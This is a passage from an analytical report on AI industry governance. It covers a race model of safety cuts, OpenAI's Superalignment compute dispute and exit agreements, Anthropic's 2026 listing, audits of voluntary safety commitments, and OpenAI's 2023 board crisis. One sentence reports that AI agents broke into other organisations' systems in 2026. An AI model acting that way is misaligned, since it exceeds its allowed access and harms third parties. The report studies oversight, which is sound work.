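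In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), and if that figure is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

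The teams in this model suffer the full effects of a disaster, but they take risks anyway because losing the race is also bad. Making a company bear the harm it causes will therefore not always make it careful, particularly if its managers think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. This result is awkward for developers who justify staying at the frontier by saying that less responsible companies would otherwise lead.

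Information about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes more risk the smaller its lead is. With the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. An audit that reports how far each company has got could therefore intensify a race, whereas one that reports whether each company completed its tests could build the trust that Askell and colleagues describe.

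Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified. It has a single finishing line and the same level of enmity between all teams, and a team that adds safety always lowers its score. Adding teams does not always raise the risk, and can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The percentages are not estimates for the real industry, but they show that ordinary rivalry can produce great danger without anyone wanting it.

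### Chips, testing time and silence at OpenAI

A conflict of interest is visible inside a company when safety work and commercial work need the same resource and managers have to choose between them. It is harder to prove that money decided the choice, since the managers may have had other reasons, and a commercial incentive is not evidence that they acted on it.

In the best-documented case, in July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between rounds, its superiors routinely refused. One source said nobody had defined the pledge, so it could have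 meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight others who left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

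OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it said publicly that it was integrating the team's work more closely with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

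The refused requests show a conflict, because chips were scarce and the managers who turned the safety team down also had products to launch. It is less clear that commercial motives explain the refusals. Altman and Brockman may have believed that the team's research was less useful than testing. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage existed from the start, though five others said it got worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. An outside auditor with access to the quarterly budgets could have checked how much computing power the team received, but would have struggled to enforce a promise that had no agreed measure.

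In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate some new models, down from months previously. It cited eight people familiar with the testing, several of whom blamed the pressure to release ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. If the report is accurate, commercial pressure and safety conflicted over testing time, much as they did over chips in the worked example. But shorter tests are not necessarily worse, and showing that safety suffered would require evidence of a hazard that they missed and longer tests would have caught.

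OpenAI's exit terms made it financially risky for former employees to tell the public about such matters. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign would also lose the equity. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its paperwork.

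A threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity. In the worked example, such agreements lower p, the chance of detection. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty needed to deter early release becomes four times as large. The agreements show that OpenAI had an interest in keeping former employees silent and had financial leverage over them. They do not show that it had a particular danger to hide, because a company may want to prevent embarrassment of any kind, so a conflict with safety remains only a possibility.

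In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories had inside knowledge of the companies' incentives, but their letter did not document a specific decision in which profit overrode safety.

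Employees do not always support caution. Many own shares, and most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 supporting Altman's return. Repeated accusations also do not necessarily add evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that *The OpenAI Files*, a report by two non-profit watchdogs, drew on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. It therefore partly repeats earlier stories.

### The pressure of a stock market listing

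Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first standalone frontier developer to do so. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's filings list about $895.4 billion in commitments for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic must make many of the payments regardless of how much capacity it uses, as CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* explains. These fixed costs make it expensive to delay a new model for long, especially because Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term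 investments before the offering, so it did not have to rush out a model to survive the following year.

Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also told investors its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. The worked example involves the same trade-off. However, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning shows that Anthropic considers a conflict between safety and commercial pressure possible, but it isn't evidence that the company has released anything too early.

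New shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry. The Tech Portal reports that its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But the founders' combined holding of about 10% was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). People who decide when to release a model therefore stand to gain or lose a great deal from the market's reaction. This is a financial conflict of interest, though the listing is too recent to show whether it has changed a decision about safety.

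OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial reason for the delay to 2027: OpenAI wanted to see how the market received its rival, Anthropic. OpenAI still relied on investors while private. Two sources told Reuters in October that it was moving quickly to secure funding before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers.

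A stock market listing can also help outsiders by giving critics information that private companies can keep to themselves. Anthropic had to publish its losses, its spending commitments and the division of power among its shareholders. But financial disclosures don't show whether anyone tested a model properly.

### Commercial reasons to be careful

Defenders of the companies can reply that safety is good for business. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to CNA, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to want a reliable one. Investors have a similar concern. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise the question of whether AI companies can grow as planned.

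Customers will pay more for AI models they value. Yeni Şafak reports that freely available models processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. These figures don't show whether customers were paying for safety or capability, so they are only weak evidence that buyers reward caution. Buyers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A company will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its records, but it has less reason to pay extra for one that won't break into somebody else's network.

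Accidents can also delay a developer's work and cost it money. Anthropic told investors that a fault discovered after release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model at significant cost, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. However, those pauses came after the harm, and in the worked example a loss that comes only if there is an accident has to be very large to deter early release.

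Revenue can also pay for safety research that a poorer company could not afford. Anthropic goes further and argues that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this position a paradox because more powerful systems are also more likely to behave in dangerous ways. The argument has some force, since researchers need access to advanced models to study their faults. But managers decide how much of a company's resources go to safety research. The Superalignment team worked at a company with large computing resources and still did not get enough of them.

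Managers may also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about money in order to analyse a worst case, but they warned that treating companies this way could become self-fulfilling. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. It is hard to explain by short-term profit alone why Anthropic put this limit ahead of keeping a very large customer. The dispute also shows that customers don't always push for more caution, since this one wanted fewer restrictions.

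## The 2023 and 2024 promises to governments, checked against the record

A promise to test can slow a race between developers if rivals and the public can tell whether each company keeps it. Companies made two large sets of such promises, one to the White House starting in July 2023 and one to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024.

### Eight commitments and no monitor

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

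The signatories promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run the model if they copied them, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated images and sound, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

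The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action".

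Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, some commitments called for third-party oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nobody therefore had a right to see evidence or compel a change.

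### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies from outside, using only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase promised, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

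The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has security controls specifically for weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it for their work. General good practice in cybersecurity earned no points. OpenAI earned the first point for its secure research environments and the third for a service that controls access to weights. The researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme, so OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but it missed the third point because its safety framework discussed access controls without saying that they restricted access to weights.

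The average company score was 52% in the paper's summary and 53% in its final table. OpenAI came first with 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 42.5%, although all of them had signed at least 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments.

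| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for every type of risk listed |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with government |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | No developer earned all three points |
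| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Many earned points by default because their models made no images or sound |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All reported capabilities, but only five reported adequate safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection gave their trust and safety teams real authority |
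| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None had a programme to help citizens understand AI in the round |

The researchers report two averages for weight security because they treated Palantir inconsistently. The average in their summary is 17%, with zeros for 11 of the 16 companies. In their table it is 23%, with ten zeros, because there they gave Palantir full marks on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Without Palantir the average is 18%, which is probably the fairest figure. On any of these counts, most signatories had published nothing that met the criteria.

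The same kind of default inflates the score for labelling. Anthropic, for example, got full marks because it made no image or audio models. The seven companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good security without describing it publicly, since the details could help a thief. But at least one developer earned each of the three points for weight security, so companies can evidently publish something on the subject.

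A zero on public reporting comes closer to showing a breach. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the criteria. Nvidia published some safety results but lost the point because none concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A zero still doesn't prove a breach, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model, and some of those models may have been too weak for the commitments to apply.

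A score of 1 can also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The signatories had committed only "generally" to protecting children, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, though they doubted that such vague commitments meant much.

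The study does not estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that had red-teamed its models for years earned the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House. The scores therefore show what companies disclosed after they signed, but not how much signing changed what they did.

### Thresholds and a deadline in Seoul

Sixteen organisations made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included Mistral, xAI and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

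AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to assess whether its models had reached those thresholds. If it could not bring the risk back below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

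A deadline for a document is much easier to check than a promise to protect children, but the companies still kept a lot of control. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why. As with the White House commitments, nobody had the job of inspecting the companies.

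The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the 10 February deadline. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. It found every company's risk thresholds vague, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

The companies do better if the only test is whether they published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) lists twelve frameworks, at a time when the commitments had 20 signatories. Ten of the twelve came from the original 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives partial credit to IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other four,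 Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing. The Midas Project's count is stricter because it also covers what the frameworks contained. Meta, for example, had published one but still failed to fulfil every part of the commitments.

Some frameworks set no conditions for halting development or deployment. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Six had both kinds of halting condition, and the frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had neither. METR set out to compare the documents, not to grade compliance. But the signatories had promised to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case, and outsiders cannot tell when that case has arrived if a framework has no conditions for stopping.

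### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Publishing a safety framework does not show that a company has kept its commitments on a particular model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a report on the model's testing and limits, until April. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians who signed an open letter that August, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March release as experimental. In response to the letter, it said that it was honouring the commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers.

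The Seoul text does not clearly support either side. The signatories promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no date for reporting on each model and did not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google has a reasonable case on the wording, but the critics have the stronger argument about the promise's purpose, because people were using the model for weeks before they could read the report. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so it ended with each side repeating its interpretation.

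### Report cards

Several groups now grade the companies without waiting for an official monitor. One of the newest scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

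All three failing companies had signed safety promises: xAI and Mistral at Seoul, and DeepSeek in December 2024, as one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a similar set. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the Chinese commitments used much the same language about red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. Promises had therefore spread across competing countries within months, but signing was a poor predictor of the grade a company later received.

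Unlike Wang and colleagues, who used yes-or-no indicators, the institute relies on expert judgment. For the previous edition, in December 2025, a panel of AI academics and governance experts graded eight companies on categories such as safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms. The panel used public material and answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed, according to Fortune (2025). Experts can judge the quality of a test, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot capture, but their grades depend more on opinion and are harder for others to reproduce. The institute is also an advocacy group, so it is not a neutral grader.

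Neither method lets outsiders inspect a company's internal work. The graders rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a developer that writes well about its safety work may outscore one that does more safety work but discloses less of it. The graders can only embarrass a company, which may have some effect if it wants to be known for safety, but a company that doesn't care about its grade can ignore the survey.

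The 2026 reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Large companies could keep most of the White House commitments without falling behind their competitors, but pausing development would have put them at risk of doing so.

### Did the promises spread good practice?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that in July 2023 no American statute required developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or publish the results. The realistic alternative to voluntary commitments was probably no commitments for some time. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and keep to the same practices across countries with different laws. This flexibility was valuable when nobody had much experience testing for these dangers, because an early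 law might have fixed a bad test in place.

The timing of the safety frameworks is the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and its second, seven months later, covered twelve. The Seoul deadline fell between the two. Some companies might have published frameworks anyway, but the deadline probably had some effect.

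Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on model weight security in the White House study, which stopped at the end of 2024. By March 2025 all three had published frameworks that included measures to protect weights. If those measures were already in place, the zeros understated the companies' security. If the companies wrote them for the frameworks, the promise to publish improved their plans. Either way, outsiders learned something without a law requiring disclosure, although a written plan does not prove that a company follows it.

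OpenAI and Anthropic also signed voluntary agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute assess new models before and after release. But Wang and colleagues found such an arrangement at only two of the 16 signatories, so whether government experts examined a model depended largely on which company built it.

The defence is therefore fairly strong as an account of how testing and reporting began, but weaker as a case for continuing to rely on promises. Companies did best where the commitment took little effort or suited them anyway, such as describing a model's capabilities or joining a forum, and worse where it meant exposing their security or saying when they would stop. Public promises can also do harm if people mistake them for action. Wang and colleagues warn that a signature can create the illusion of significant work on safety.

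The study recommends precise wording, commitments tailored to each company's role, and a public report on what each signatory has done, for example six months after signing. None of this needs a regulator, and the reports would provide answers in many of the cases where the study gave a zero. But the companies would write the reports themselves, so someone outside would need access to their records to check them.

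## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and was itself replaced

A board of directors has access to company records that outside graders lack. OpenAI's directors could inspect its books, dismiss its chief executive and remove one another. On 17 November 2023, four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four had left the board.

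### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founding certificate permanently dedicated its property to charitable purposes, so no private person could profit from it. By 2019 its leaders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit arm that could take investment.

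OpenAI (2019) called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Later investors would have lower caps. A cap of 100 times matters only if a company becomes extraordinarily valuable, which OpenAI expected to happen if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for the very capable AI it was trying to create.

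*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traced how the nonprofit's board kept control through a small company that ran both the partnership where investors and employees held their stakes and the operating company beneath it. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

Investors accepted unusual terms. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement for a related company, opened with a notice that put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned that there might never be a profit. The operating company's agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors' legal duties, as Aprill and colleagues explain, were to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, so they had no duty to maximise anyone's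 returns.

The board's rules also allowed it to act quickly. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws of January 2016. A majority of directors could remove another director by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice. The board could dismiss the chief executive without cause, but only at a meeting, which normally required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or with the written consent of all directors.

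In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three members from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. Three other directors had resigned. Had they stayed, a majority would have required five votes instead of four.

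Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board without warning and then, as the only directors left, dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous consent. OpenAI's public announcement did not describe the procedure, so the board may have acted differently. OpenAI also seems to have amended the bylaws by March 2019, when it listed eight directors, one more than the 2016 version allowed, so these rules may have changed before the removal.

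### Five days in November

Altman learned of his removal on a video call around noon in California on Friday 17 November, five to ten minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on another call within half an hour. OpenAI (2023) then announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the board's work and that the directors no longer had confidence in him, but gave no examples and no date for the vote. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

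According to the announcement, Brockman would give up the chair but stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that day, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony is secondhand, so it is weak evidence about the calls.

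By Saturday 18 November investors were trying to bring Altman back. Bloomberg News named Microsoft and Thrive Capital, and The Information named Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global Management. Altman had gathered advisers at his San Francisco home, according to a later New Yorker investigation, and insisted that every director who had supported his removal resign. The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return but missed the deadline for doing so.

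On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the directors had put in charge two days earlier, intended to rehire both men, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, reportedly after two other technology executives declined. They also approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who refused to discuss a deal that could have led to a merger. Dozens of employees announced their resignations when they heard about Shear. Shear himself threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

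Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, joined by Brockman, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions, three days after defending them to the staff.

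The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation of his conduct. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

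### What each party could threaten

The directors kept their legal authority throughout the five days. Nobody outside the board could vote them out, so the pressure on them came from other kinds of power.

| Party | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Keep Altman out, appoint someone else, refuse to resign | Money, computing power and the support of the staff |
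| Microsoft | Withhold computing power, hire OpenAI's staff | A seat or vote on the nonprofit's board |
| Other investors | Withhold money, including in a pending share sale | A vote on who sat on the board |
| Employees | Leave together | A vote on who sat on the board |
| Altman | Refuse to return unless others met his conditions | A seat on the board |

Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI, partly as computing credits. Fortune (2023) judged that Microsoft's power to withhold the computing behind OpenAI's technology gave it even more leverage than its capital did. Microsoft publicly offered Altman a job, which gave him an alternative to returning and gave OpenAI's researchers somewhere to follow him.

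Employees stood to cash in some of their shares in a sale that Thrive Capital was preparing to lead, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Aprill and colleagues argue that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain from the sale. A mass departure would also have destroyed most of the value employees hoped to sell, so they had good reason to threaten to leave and to hope that the board would give way first.

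Employees may also have had motives other than money. Murati testified in 2026 that she had feared "the company completely blowing up", which someone without shares could also have feared. Toner has claimed that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. Some people presumably also signed because they thought he was good at his job. The number of signatures is evidence of how much pressure the board faced, but we can't tell from it how much of the support came from each motive.

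Altman had bargaining power because others were demanding his return. When he testified in 2026, an opposing lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, they included dismissing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman could see during those days that his return was not yet certain. When he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

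The directors also had evidence, but they made little use of it. Their statement gave employees no reason to doubt Altman beyond the directors' word. Shear demanded evidence, and Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

### The case against Altman

Altman is accused of misleading the people whose job was to supervise him. The evidence took two and a half years to emerge, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from criticising the company. It includes the directors' public explanations, a file of internal messages and sworn testimony. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an interview because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and have to answer the other side's questions. But the trial took place well over two years after the events, and most of the witnesses had a stake in how people saw them.

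The directors' first statement shows the reason they gave at the time, but it is weak evidence that the reason was true. On 29 November 2023, Toner wrote that the decision to remove Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

In May 2024 she went much further. Fortune (2024) quotes her telling The TED AI Show that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult "by withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", and in some cases by "outright lying". Her best-known example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej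 Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk was suing Altman, so she was not a neutral witness. Still, the two former directors give much the same account of the release, and they describe a failure to inform the board, which is less serious than lying to it.

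Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He maintained that he did not benefit from it. She made the unproven allegation that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied screenshots of him being manipulative.

Toner's claims about safety reviews are the most relevant to oversight. She said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also reportedly kept from the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's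 approval. If the account is accurate, the board was worse off than if it had heard nothing, because a director who hears that a committee has approved a change has no obvious reason to look further.

The largest known collection of documents is Sutskever's. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled about 70 annotated pages of internal messages, documents and photographs at the board's request. They accused Altman of "a consistent pattern" of behaviour that included lying, and of misrepresenting facts to managers and directors, especially about safety. The reporters discuss their article in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) points out that Altman gave the reporters numerous interviews, so he had a chance to respond. Messages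 from the time are better evidence than later memories, but Altman's accusers chose which messages to include, and people who select messages to prove a pattern will probably leave out whatever doesn't fit.

Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If he remembered correctly, his doubts began long before Altman reduced his role at the company in October 2023, a month before the vote. This counts against the suspicion that he acted out of resentment over his reduced role. His public apology makes it harder to know what he believed by 20 November. He regretted taking part in the board's actions, but that does not mean he withdrew the contents of the dossier.

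The jury saw McCauley's recorded deposition on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice reports that she described "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the board did not have "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". McCauley and Toner, who also testified, were each defending their own vote.

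Murati is harder to dismiss on those grounds because she criticised Altman but wanted him to remain chief executive. Mike Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, reported that she had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the vote. In recorded testimony heard in court on 6 May 2026, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had undermined her, set executives against each other and at times deceived her. Bloomberg Government reports that she accused Musk of "creating chaos", but the fuller account in Khaleej Times makes it fairly clear that she meant Altman. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some interest in OpenAI's reputation.

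In her most serious allegation, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models' safety before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

Musk's lawyers made a broader claim, probably about the same episode. They contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. OpenAI had announced the model eleven days before his removal. Murati's answer is evidence of what Altman told her and that she believed it was untrue, but it does not establish that the model was released without a review or that it was unsafe.

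Another witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired at $1,500 an hour, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. As an expert witness, he assumed that the lawyers' version of the facts was true, so his opinion bears on how a board should respond to such an act, not on whether it happened.

### The case for Altman

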